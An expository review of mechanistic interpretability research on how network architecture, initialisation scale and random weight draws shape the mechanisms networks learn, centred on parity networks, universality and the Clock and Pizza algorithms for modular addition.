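# How network architecture and weight initialisation affect which interpretable mechanisms a neural network learns

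## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure starts with random weights and changes them little by little until the network does its task well on a set of examples. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that examines the inner workings of trained networks to find out how they arrive at their answers. One of its open questions is whether two networks that learn the same task also learn the same way of doing it and, if not, why. Two possible causes are the architecture, which is the network's fixed design, and the initialisation, which is the random weights that training starts from.

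The difference is visible in parity, a small task in which a network reads a string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one digit to the next, on this task. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then searched each network for the smallest group of internal units that carries the parity. To test a group, they let the network read one string, replaced the values of the group's units with the values those units take after a different string, and let the network read on. If the output then followed the parity of the other string, the group had carried the parity. They required a success rate above 90%. The smallest group that met this threshold had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen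 and four in one, a difference that could not be detected by testing the networks' answers alone.

How much this proves depends on the threshold for passing the test. A group that succeeds 91% of the time passes, while one that succeeds 89% of the time fails. In ten of the networks, the count also changed during training while accuracy stayed the same, so a different count need not mean a different method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes a bolder claim, reporting two distinct algorithms in networks that add numbers on a clock face. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two algorithms are the same.

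### What a network is made of

The basic unit, or neuron, takes in several numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function φ:

y = φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of φ is the ReLU, which keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result y is the neuron's activation. Weights are fixed after training, whereas activations depend on the input. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. The network's architecture includes the number of neurons in each layer (its width), the number of layers (the network's depth), the choice of φ, and which parts connect to which.

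Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, add attention heads. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, and an attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, the head divides a total of 1 into shares among the tokens it can read from, then copies in a mixture of their information in those proportions. The shares depend on the text, so a head can attend to the previous word in one sentence and to a name ten words back in another.

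The terms for what training builds out of these parts come largely from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve at a certain angle. It corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and sometimes to a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features or components, together with the weights between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. In the network InceptionV1, for example, Olah and colleagues found neurons that detect curves by combining cruder curve detectors from an earlier layer. The connecting weights are positive along the shape of the curve, and detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit these neurons. "Mechanism" is a broader term for the computation by which a network produces a behaviour,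 and a mechanism has to be described at a stated level of detail, for reasons explained below.

### Scale, draw and seed

Training cannot start with all weights at zero, because every neuron in a layer would then compute the same thing and receive the same corrections. Software therefore picks the starting weights at random, usually from a bell curve centred on zero. The usual rule gives each weight a variance of c/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron and c is a constant, often 1 or 2. For a neuron with 128 inputs and c = 2, the variance is 2/128, or about 0.016, and the standard deviation is 0.125, so roughly two thirds of the weights fall between −0.125 and 0.125. Dividing by n keeps signals from growing too large in wide networks, since a sum of many random terms grows with the number of terms. Setting c = 2 compensates for the ReLU, which zeroes about half of the sums and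 so halves the average squared signal that reaches the next layer.

Many papers use "initialisation" for two separate things, the scale of a network's starting weights and the random draw that sets their pattern. Write each starting weight as w = σz, where z is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The initialisation scale is σ, which the experimenter chooses, and the random draw is the collection of z values. Raising σ from 0.125 to 0.5 with the same z values makes every weight four times as large without changing their pattern. Taking new z values with the same σ changes the pattern but not the scale. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. This list is useful, but "initial parameters" still combines scale and draw.

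The scale also depends on the architecture. Under the usual rule, a neuron with 512 inputs gets starting weights half as large as one with 128 inputs. An experiment that compares a narrow network with a wide one therefore changes both the width and the size of the starting weights, unless the experimenter corrects for it.

A third word, "seed", causes more confusion because a seed can control more than the starting weights. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and the same seed gives the same sequence of random numbers. Besides the starting weights, that sequence may decide the order in which the network sees its training examples, the split between training and test examples, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Two runs (complete trainings of a network) with different seeds can differ in all of these. Zhong and colleagues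 trained on a random 80% of the 3,481 possible sums modulo 59 and fed in the whole training set at every step, so the order of examples could not matter. With different seeds, such runs can differ only in the random draw of starting weights and, if each run makes its own split, in which examples they train on.

Fixing the seed does not make training fully reproducible. Processors keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can slightly change a long sum, and graphics chips may add in a different order from one run to the next. The differences start in the last digits and can grow over thousands of training steps.

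### Three hypotheses about causes

It is natural to guess at a division of labour between architecture, scale and draw.

On the first hypothesis, the architecture determines which computations are possible and which of those are easy for training to reach. *Zoom In* describes what training found, but researchers can also train a network to use a method they choose. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes one explicit program, compiles it into a transformer, and then trains new, randomly initialised models under an objective that pushes them to carry out the same program. The models had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 attention heads, and internal vectors of 32 to 2,048 numbers, so one method can evidently fit into very different designs. Ordinary training doesn't push a network towards a chosen program, so if architecture matters in practice for networks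 like these, it probably does so by affecting which computations are easy to reach.

The second hypothesis is that the scale of the starting weights determines whether there is any learned structure to interpret. A network with large starting weights already contains many random features, and training may succeed by recombining them with small adjustments, whereas with small weights, training may have to build features suited to the task.

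The third hypothesis is that the random draw picks among solutions of similar quality. A new draw would then change which neurons do a job, or which of several equally good features appear, but accuracy and the general method would stay the same. A new draw that led the network to an entirely different method would count against this hypothesis.

All three could be wrong, and they could interact. The random draw of initial weights might matter a great deal in one architecture and hardly at all in another. The training data, its order, and the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) could also explain which mechanisms a network learns. The data is a serious rival explanation for agreement between networks in particular. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews findings that internal representations are similar across random initialisations, widths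 and architectures, and suggests that in many settings the similarity may come from structure in the data.

### Levels at which two networks can agree

Whether two networks "do the same thing" depends on which of four levels we compare: outputs, algorithm, representation or individual components.

Two networks agree in their outputs if they give the same answer to every input. This is stricter than equal accuracy, since two networks that are each right 99% of the time can fail on different examples. Output agreement still reveals little about how the networks work internally. He et al. constructed a recurrent network of four noisy parity units and a loop-free chain with exactly the same output probabilities at a chosen delay. No number of input–output trials at that delay can tell the two apart, but recording a single interior unit does so with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

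An algorithm is the sequence of steps that turns an input into an output. One imaginary parity network might store a single bit and flip it at every 1, while another might count the 1s and check at the end whether the count is even. These networks give the same outputs but use different algorithms. How finely to describe the steps is a choice. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give the example of breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links. Programmers can write it with different data structures and get very different machine code, but it is still breadth-first search. In the same way, they argue, the apparently conflicting accounts of modular addition all describe one abstract algorithm.

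At the level of representation, the question is whether the networks encode the same features in the same geometric arrangement. Two bit-flipping networks could each store the bit along one direction in their activations, but the two directions could differ. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes counting features as the same if a rotation aligns one network's directions with the other's. A testable consequence is that, once the rotation is corrected for, tools that work on activations should transfer between networks better than tools that work on weights. The paper's evidence is early, since it comes from a toy model and Pythia-70m, a small language model.

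The most demanding level is agreement between individual components, which requires the same neurons or heads to do the same jobs in different networks. The numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, because two neurons can be swapped along with all their incoming and outgoing connections without changing what the network computes. Any comparison therefore has to allow for such relabelling first. Trott makes the same point about attention heads and offers looser criteria instead: whether heads with the same function sit at a similar depth, connect to similar partners, occupy similar regions of the space of weights, or emerge at a similar point in training. The last criterion is independent of the four levels, since two networks could end up alike after developing in a different order.

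### Strong and weak universality

The idea that separately trained networks converge is called the universality hypothesis. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), an early direct test, trained four image classifiers with the same architecture from different random initialisations. Their top-1 accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. Li and colleagues matched each neuron in one network to the neuron in the same layer of another whose activations correlated best with its own over the validation images. In the first layer, the best matches had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Many features had a near-perfect counterpart, while others seemed to belong to only one network. Groups of neurons often spanned the same low-dimensional space in both networks, but the individual neurons divided it up differently, so the networks shared a representation without sharing its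 components.

Olah and colleagues extended the idea to circuits: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in several architectures, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and VGG19. They called this evidence anecdotal. They also noted that different features can correlate strongly, as a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would, so correlation alone doesn't show that two features are the same. A proper test would require finding matching features over several layers and then showing that the weights between them match too.

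In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) divided the hypothesis into a strong and a weak form. Strong universality holds that models trained in similar ways all arrive at the same features and circuits. Weak universality holds that they follow common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. The researchers trained networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into the single reordering that has the same effect. There is a short list of mathematical ways to encode such reorderings as matrices, and by their analysis every network used encodings from this list. The choice and number of encodings varied across 50 seeds with the same architecture and data, and the six-dimensional encoding never appeared. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. The case for the weak form is now less secure because,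 as McCracken and colleagues recount, Stander and co-workers later examined networks trained under identical conditions and concluded that they use a different kind of circuit. This disagreement does not affect the finding that networks vary between seeds.

The answer determines how far findings about one network apply to others. Olah and colleagues compare the worst case to a biology in which every species has cells with completely different parts, so that studying cells in general would make little sense. If the strong form held, researchers could compile and consult something like a periodic table of features. If even the weak form failed, they would have to study each important model from scratch, and so would anyone auditing a model for hidden mechanisms behind good behaviour.

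Language models illustrate the difficulty. He and colleagues repeated their overwriting test on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, and on five models with the same architecture that share one training recipe and differ only in seed. The models had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and all six did so at least 98.9% of the time. In GPT-2 small, the smallest group of heads sufficient to carry the answer had three heads. In each of the other five, exactly one pair was sufficient. The training recipe could explain this difference as easily as the seed, but under a stricter threshold of 95%, the five models that differ only in seed also varied, with some needing two heads and others three.

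## How attention and input wiring change a network's method for modular addition

In modular addition, counting starts again from 0 when a sum reaches the modulus p. On a clock face, for example, p = 12, so 8 + 6 gives 2. The network receives two numbers, a and b, as symbols and must output (a + b) mod p. Nothing in the symbols indicates that 8 lies between 7 and 9. Researchers use this task to test whether architecture determines a network's method, because it is small enough for them to run every possible input and inspect every weight.

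The network first looks up an embedding for each number, a list of values (128 in most of the networks below) that training adjusts. After training, the embeddings often lie on circles. On a circle of frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 360° × ka/p, or w_k·a in radians, with w_k = 2πk/p. A clock face has p = 12 and k = 1, so neighbouring numbers are 30° apart. With p = 59 and k = 17, the step from 0 to 1 is about 104°, and the numbers are still evenly spaced but out of order. Most networks learn several circles, and their frequencies differ from run to run.

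*Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) examines why networks arrange answers in a circle, when p answers can be pushed furthest apart by using p − 1 dimensions. It compares the two arrangements for addition modulo 97. In its analysis, the 96-dimensional arrangement improves the training loss over the circle by no more than a constant, however many answers there are. But it also incurs a larger penalty from weight decay, which penalises large weights, and this difference grows in proportion to the number of answers. The circle therefore has the lower total loss when weight decay is above a small critical strength. The analysis treats a single circle, so it explains the shape better than it explains why networks learn several circles.

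### Two ways to add on a circle

The Clock method, which Neel Nanda and co-workers found in a one-layer transformer, adds the two angles. For 8 + 6, the angles are 240° and 180°. They sum to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.

Zhong and colleagues described a second method, called Pizza, which uses the midpoint between the two points. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies in the direction 210°, at a distance of 0.87 from the centre of a circle with radius 1. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, so the answer is again 2. The midpoint sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the average of the two angles, but doubling gives the same result for both. For 11 + 1, the angles 330° and 30° average 180°, while the midpoint lies at 0°. Doubling either direction gives 0°, which is correct because 11 + 1 is 0 modulo 12.

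Pizza fails when two numbers are at opposite points on the circle. The numbers 1 and 7 sit at 30° and 210°, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction to double. The pairs 2 and 8 and 3 and 9 have the same midpoint, so it can't distinguish the three sums, which are 8, 10 and 0 modulo 12. If p is odd, no two points are exactly opposite, but some come close. With p = 59, the closest midpoints are only 0.027 from the centre, where a small error can greatly change the direction.

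A network gives every candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and the highest logit wins. On a single circle, the two methods give these logits:

Clock: cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Both formulas contain a cosine that peaks at c = a + b. The Pizza formula multiplies this cosine by the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the correct answer, 2, scores 1 under Clock and 0.87 under Pizza. The nearest wrong answers, 1 and 3, each score 0.87 under Clock and 0.75 under Pizza. For 1 + 7, the midpoint is at the centre, so all twelve candidates score 0 under Pizza.

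Clock and Pizza need different operations. Clock has to produce the cosine and sine of a sum of angles, and, with θ for the angle of a and ψ for the angle of b,

cos(θ + ψ) = cos θ cos ψ − sin θ sin ψ,

so it must multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Learned attention can do this, because a head's shares depend on the tokens and multiply the information that it copies. With fixed shares, the attention layer can only add the embeddings, and their sum is twice the midpoint. It remains to double an angle, for which absolute values are enough. If the midpoint has coordinates x = r cos t and y = r sin t, then |x| − |y| = r(|cos t| − |sin t|), which is roughly r cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons make an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

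With two absolute values the approximation is crude. At t = 210°, |cos t| − |sin t| is 0.37, whereas cos 2t is 0.5. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how a trained Pizza network does better. Its MLP, the layer of ordinary neurons after the attention, has 512 neurons, most of which respond mainly to one frequency. The neurons for a given frequency have different phases φ (the shift of a neuron's wave along the circle), spread fairly evenly, and the phase of each neuron's output weights is almost exactly 2φ. Their sum approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle under the curve:

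∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Here s is w_k(a + b)/2, and φ ranges from −π to π. The right-hand side is the Pizza logit apart from its distance factor and a constant. Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers.

### Attention as a dial

Zhong and colleagues first compared two one-layer transformers trained on sums modulo 59. Model A had constant attention, so it simply added the embeddings, and Model B had ordinary learned attention. By their tests, Model A used Pizza and Model B used Clock. (One sentence of the paper swaps the labels, but all its measurements point this way.)

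The clearest evidence came from restricting the embeddings to a few circles. With a single circle, Model A got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected if Pizza fails on nearly opposite points. With three circles, its accuracy rose to 91.4%. Model B reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b. On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula accounted for more than 99% of the variance in Model A's logits, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

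With its full embeddings, Model A reaches 100% accuracy, partly because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is not nearly opposite on another. It also has companion circles with twice the frequency of the main ones. Doubling the frequency brings opposite points together: on a clock face with steps of 60° instead of 30°, 1 and 7 both land at 60°. Zhong and colleagues found that the trained network keeps 99.7% accuracy without these companions, but Yip and colleagues give them a larger role. They argue that the doubled frequencies compensate for Pizza's failures at nearly opposite pairs, which would explain why the logits of supposed Pizza networks look closer to Clock's. If so, the logits of a complete network are a poor guide to what its neurons do.

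Zhong and colleagues devised two measures to classify networks in bulk. One, gradient symmetricity, is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradient with respect to the embedding of a and its gradient with respect to the embedding of b, averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. Pizza treats the two inputs alike, so it scores near 100%, while multiplication lowers the score by making the effect of a depend on b. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%.

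Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answers' logits among input pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by their spread among all pairs. A low value means that a − b explains most of the variation, as the Pizza formula implies. The usual dividing line is about 0.4, and Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

The main experiment turned attention into a dial. The attention rate α mixes a head's learned shares M with a matrix J in which every entry is 1:

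M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

At α = 0 attention is constant, as in Model A, and at α = 1 it is fully learned, as in Model B. Yip and colleagues describe α the other way round. Zhong and colleagues trained many one-layer transformers of width 128 with random values of α. The two measures mostly indicated Pizza at low α and Clock at high α, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. When they also varied the width from 32 to 512, the boundary moved to higher α in wider networks. They suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable, while an attention share remains a single number at any width.

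Both variables are somewhat confounded. Under the usual initialisation rule, a wider network also starts with smaller weights, so the effect of width may partly be an effect of initialisation scale. In the formula for M′, the learned shares for the two tokens add up to 1 and the fixed ones add up to 2, so moving from learned towards fixed attention also increases the total weight that attention gives to the embeddings.

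Learned attention does not guarantee Clock either. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues obtained a network with full attention (α = 1) and width 1,024 that had a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which makes it Pizza by their definition. In another network with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and gradually disappeared. Both results suggest that architecture affects which method a network is likely to learn but does not determine it.

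The boundary also describes only a minority of the networks, because the plots that show it include only runs that reached 100% validation accuracy and passed a test for circular embeddings. Circular embeddings appeared in 34.31% of the one-layer transformers, and in 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. Some of the other networks had embeddings that looked like lines or looping curves when plotted.

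McCracken and colleagues attribute such curves to which principal components are plotted. Each plot shows two of these components, which are the directions in which the embeddings vary most. In a network they trained modulo 91, one component had frequency 35 and the other had frequency 8, so the points traced a looping figure even though each frequency had its own circle. This probably doesn't explain all the discarded runs, because the circularity test scores each of the first four components separately, by how closely it follows a single wave. Two clean waves of different frequencies would therefore pass. A network that failed must have had at least one component that blended several frequencies or was not a wave at all.

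### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken and colleagues see Clock and Pizza as instances of one abstract algorithm, which builds on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 satisfies both.

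A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so a network cannot follow this recipe exactly. The proposed algorithm, called the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, is a looser version. A neuron whose input follows a wave of frequency k is active on a stretch of neighbouring points on that frequency's circle. For example, Model A has a circle of frequency 15. Since 15 × 4 = 60, which is 1 modulo 59, neighbours on this circle differ by 4, and a neuron that responds strongly to a also responds strongly to a + 4 and a − 4. McCracken and colleagues call such a stretch an approximate coset, by analogy with an exact coset, such as all the numbers with remainder 3. The neurons of each frequency raise the logits of the correct answer and a different set of candidates around it, so after a few frequencies the correct answer stands out.

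A network needs only a few frequencies to distinguish the correct answer from the wrong ones. By one estimate, if it uses at least ln p random frequencies, where p is the modulus, there is about an even chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every wrong answer's by more than 15% of the maximum score. For p = 59, ln p is 4.1, so five frequencies would be enough. The derivation relies on rough approximations, but the number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, up to moduli of about 4,000 for the transformers.

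McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with constant and with learned attention, each with one to four layers, using ten seeds for every combination of learning rate and weight decay. The great majority of first-layer neurons closely fitted the sum of two waves of the same frequency, one in a and one in b. Replacing the neurons with their fitted curves left accuracy at 100% across much of the range of settings. In the later layers of transformers, the fit needed another term that depends directly on a + b.

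How far the abstract algorithm unifies these networks depends on what it rules out. McCracken and colleagues prove that neurons are active only on approximate cosets or combinations of them, but they also note that every wave-shaped neuron meets the definition, so the real evidence is the fitted curves. The abstract algorithm leaves open how a network gets from a and b to the groups of candidates, which one network could do by multiplying coordinates and another by taking midpoints. McCracken and colleagues accept that very different Clock and Pizza circuits can compute the features. At this level of abstraction, their finding is compatible with everything the attention-rate experiment measured.

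### A disc in both kinds of transformer

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a team that overlaps with McCracken's, go further and claim that the Clock circuit does not occur naturally in practice. They start from the fitted form of a first-layer neuron, before its ReLU:

N(a, b) = cos(w_k a + φ_L) + cos(w_k b + φ_R)

The phases φ_L and φ_R are the shifts of the neuron's two waves. If both equal φ, the formula for the cosine of a sum turns this into

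N(a, b) = cos φ (cos w_k a + cos w_k b) − sin φ (sin w_k a + sin w_k b).

Every neuron of that frequency then mixes the same two quantities, whatever its φ. These quantities are the coordinates of twice the Pizza midpoint, and over all pairs (a, b) they fill out a disc. If the two phases vary independently from neuron to neuron, the four quantities cos w_k a, sin w_k a, cos w_k b and sin w_k b stay separate. The pairs then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for a and another for b. A Clock network should show a single circle at this stage, with each pair's position determined by its sum alone.

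Neurons of this form contain no products, so they cannot produce the Clock circle. This conclusion follows from the assumed form, so the argument against Clock in trained networks depends on how well their neurons fit that form.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore downloaded Model A and Model B and examined the first-layer neurons for one frequency in each. In both models, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance, and the pairs formed a disc. An MLP that adds the embeddings gave the same result. A second MLP concatenated the embeddings, placing them end to end so that each neuron had separate weights for a and b. In this MLP, four dimensions each captured about 25% of the variance, and the pairs formed a torus.

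The disc in Model B is hard to reconcile with the Clock interpretation but doesn't rule it out. The tests with isolated circles showed that Model B's outputs still behave differently from Model A's. The remaining variance of under 1% may also matter more than its size suggests, because the two main coordinates are close to zero for nearly opposite pairs, so something else has to determine the answer. One candidate is an additional term in a + b, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report in a few first-layer neurons when attention is learned. Clock produces this kind of term by multiplying. They conclude that the network uses attention as a non-linearity too weak to give all the neurons this form.

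The researchers trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most strongly. A neuron with equal phases has this maximum on the diagonal, where a = b. The maxima were on the diagonal for the adding MLP, on or near it for both transformers, and widely scattered for the concatenating MLP. The researchers then compared these distributions between designs using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions and larger for more different ones. They also used it to compare the designs on the two older measures, computing gradient symmetricity over all 59³ combinations (about 205,000) instead of a sample of 100.

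| Designs compared | Location of strongest response | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Adding MLP and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Adding MLP and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Constant attention and concatenating MLP | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Learned attention and concatenating MLP | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
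| Adding and concatenating MLPs | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

The two kinds of transformer, with constant and learned attention, are the closest pair by all three measures. (For the location of the strongest response, a figure in the paper gives 0.024 instead of 0.034.) But on gradient symmetricity, the distance between them is more than half the distance between constant attention and concatenation, which does not support the paper's conclusion that they are very close under every metric. The main text also calls the adding MLP and the transformers nearly the same, while the appendix concludes from the two older measures that the transformers are far from adding vectors.

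Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the two older measures detect whether the neurons' two phases differ, because the adding MLP and the concatenating MLP sit at nearly opposite extremes on both. Networks with learned attention range widely between these extremes and overlap with constant-attention networks, so neither measure always separates the two types of attention network. Their account replaces two distinct methods with a scale from equal to unequal phases, along which learned attention allows a network to move further.

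A separate test used topology, which classifies shapes by their holes. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed cavity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined 100 seeds for each design at depths of one, two and three layers. In the first layer, the adding MLP and both transformers mostly had discs, while the concatenating MLP had a torus. In later layers, the concatenating MLP went directly from a torus to a circle, while the other designs had either a circle or a disc that had not yet become one.

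Differences in training settings weaken the comparison between designs. The learning rate was 0.00075 with learned attention and 0.00025 with constant attention, and the weight penalty was 25 times as strong with learned attention. These differences could create a contrast between the designs or hide one. The study also differs from the attention-rate experiment. It tests only the two extremes of the attention rate, uses a different form of weight decay, and trains on small batches, whereas Zhong and colleagues used the whole training set at each step. These problems don't affect the disc found in the original Model B, but that result comes from a single network.

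### Adding and concatenating

Papers from 2026 still use the names Clock and Pizza. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) presents them as two solutions to the same task and also credits the approximate Chinese Remainder account with unifying them. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes the trained transformer's method as Clock.

The disagreement is partly about the level of description, because the networks can share an abstract algorithm, as McCracken and colleagues argue, and still differ in how they combine a and b. The claim that attention selects one of two separate circuits looks doubtful now that the leading example of Clock has turned out to contain a Pizza disc. There is better support for the weaker claim that learned attention allows a network to treat the two inputs less symmetrically, and that the logits of such networks often depend less on a − b.

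The evidence for the effect of concatenation is stronger, because both sides of the dispute found it. In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues report that one-layer networks that concatenate the embeddings have much higher distance irrelevance and fewer circular embeddings than ones that add them. One reason is that when a network adds two embeddings from a shared table, each neuron applies the same weights to both numbers, so its waves in a and b must have the same phase, which produces the disc. Concatenation gives each neuron separate weights for the two numbers, so the phases can differ. The resulting torus also avoids Pizza's problem with opposite points, since none of its points lies near the centre and its neurons together respond about equally strongly to every pair.

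The constant-attention transformer does not quite perform pure addition. Besides the sum of the embeddings, its MLP receives a direct copy of the second number's embedding through the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. This allows the phases to differ slightly and may be why such networks spread a little off the diagonal.

Another variant in the same appendix suggests that the wiring matters even where it does not force the outcome. Zhong and colleagues trained a network that adds its embeddings but looks up a and b in two separate tables. Its embeddings had 256 dimensions, enough to give each of the 59 values of a and each of the 59 values of b its own dimension, so it could have kept a and b apart and produced the same first-layer responses as the concatenating network. But after training, it behaved roughly like the network with one shared table.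 The difference between the two-table network and the concatenating network must therefore come from which solutions training reaches easily.

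## How the random draw of weights selects among equivalent solutions

Modular addition has many equally good solutions. If the modulus p is prime, multiplying every number by the same m, where m is not a multiple of p, relabels the numbers and preserves sums, because ma + mb = m(a + b). Relabelling inputs and outputs in this way turns a network that adds on the circle of frequency k into one that uses frequency mk. The new network has the same weights in a different order and the same loss over the full table of sums. Frequencies k and p − k trace the same circle in opposite directions, so p = 59 gives 29 interchangeable circles.

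The task therefore doesn't determine which of these circles a network learns, and neither does the usual distribution of starting weights, which treats all numbers alike. Every frequency should appear equally often over many runs. In a single run, the circles learned must depend on the random draw of weights and, if the experimenter holds some sums back for testing, on which sums are used for training.

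Single frequencies work about equally well, but sets of several do not. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026; a different team from the He and colleagues of the parity experiment) built networks of 128 neurons by hand for p = 23 and measured the loss for every possible set of frequencies of a given size. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency (standard deviation 0.02) and 0.029 with four (standard deviation 0.016), so some sets of four have much lower loss than others.

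### How one frequency takes over a neuron

He and colleagues also trained two-layer networks with 512 neurons on all 529 sums modulo 23. Each neuron has an input weight θ[j] for every number j and an output weight ξ[c] for every candidate answer c. For inputs x and y, the neuron adds θ[x] and θ[y], applies its activation function, and adds the result times ξ[c] to the logit of c. Any list of 23 weights can be written as a constant plus waves of eleven frequencies:

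θ[j] = constant + Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖj + φₖ)

ξ[j] = constant + Σₖ βₖ cos(wₖj + ψₖ)

Here αₖ and βₖ are the magnitudes of the waves, and φₖ and ψₖ are their phases. Before training, each neuron contained all eleven frequencies at roughly similar strengths. After training, each of the 512 neurons had a single frequency left, and its output phase was twice its input phase. Yip and colleagues had measured the same pattern in transformers.

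The doubling has a simple explanation if the activation function is the square, which He and colleagues use for their theory. Squaring cos(wx + φ) + cos(wy + φ) produces, among other terms, cos(w(x + y) + 2φ). Multiplying this by the output wave cos(wc + ψ) gives

½ cos(w(x + y − c) + D), where D = 2φ − ψ,

plus a term that cancels out when many neurons with different phases are added together. If the phase gap D is zero, this wave peaks at the correct answer, c = x + y. If D is 90°, the peak is a quarter of a turn away from it, and if D is 180°, the correct answer gets the lowest score of all. In general, the height of the wave at the correct answer is proportional to cos D.

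It makes sense, then, that cos D also governs growth. At the start of training, the magnitudes and the gap for each frequency follow these approximate equations, where t is training time:

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

(The paper's main text has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but the derivation in its appendix gives a plus, as does a conservation law that the paper proves.) While the gap D is within 90° of zero, both magnitudes grow, and each speeds up the growth of the other. Meanwhile, the sine term rotates the phases in the shorter direction until the gap closes. If a frequency's gap starts between 90° and 270°, its magnitudes first shrink and start to grow only once the gap is within 90° of zero.

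Two assumptions make the equations this simple. First, the starting weights must be small, so that the network initially gives all 23 answers nearly equal probability and each neuron's corrections depend only on its own weights. Second, the activation function must be the square, which keeps the frequencies within a neuron from mixing. Under these conditions, no frequency slows another's growth during the competition.

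He et al. prove that when all frequencies in a neuron start with the same magnitude, κ, the one with the smallest misalignment dominates after a time of order log p/(pκ), with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows. The misalignment should be the distance from D to zero around the circle, which is the smaller of D and 360° − D. One passage of the paper defines it as the larger of the two, while the proof uses the smaller. Under the larger-value definition, the frequency with the smallest misalignment would actually be the worst-aligned one.

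Three frequencies with equal magnitudes and gaps of 20°, 100° and 250° have misalignments of 20°, 100° and 110°. The misprinted definition would instead give 340°, 260° and 250°, and the last frequency would appear most likely to dominate. The table shows the output magnitude β, relative to its starting value, from a numerical solution of the equations. Time is in units of 1/(pκ).

| Starting gap | Misalignment | cos D at the start | β at time 0.5 | β at time 0.6 |
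|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 20° | 0.94 | 3.9 | 17 |
| 100° | 100° | −0.17 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 250° | 110° | −0.34 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The two slower frequencies shrink only slightly at first, with output magnitudes falling by about 0.3% and 1.2% before they start to grow. They lose out because they start growing later, and growth accelerates so strongly that a short delay decides the outcome.

As long as the weights are small enough for the equations to apply, the random draw determines which frequency wins, and the initialisation scale affects only how long that takes. Multiplying all starting magnitudes by the same factor changes the speed of the competition but not its course. Halving κ, for example, makes everything take twice as long.

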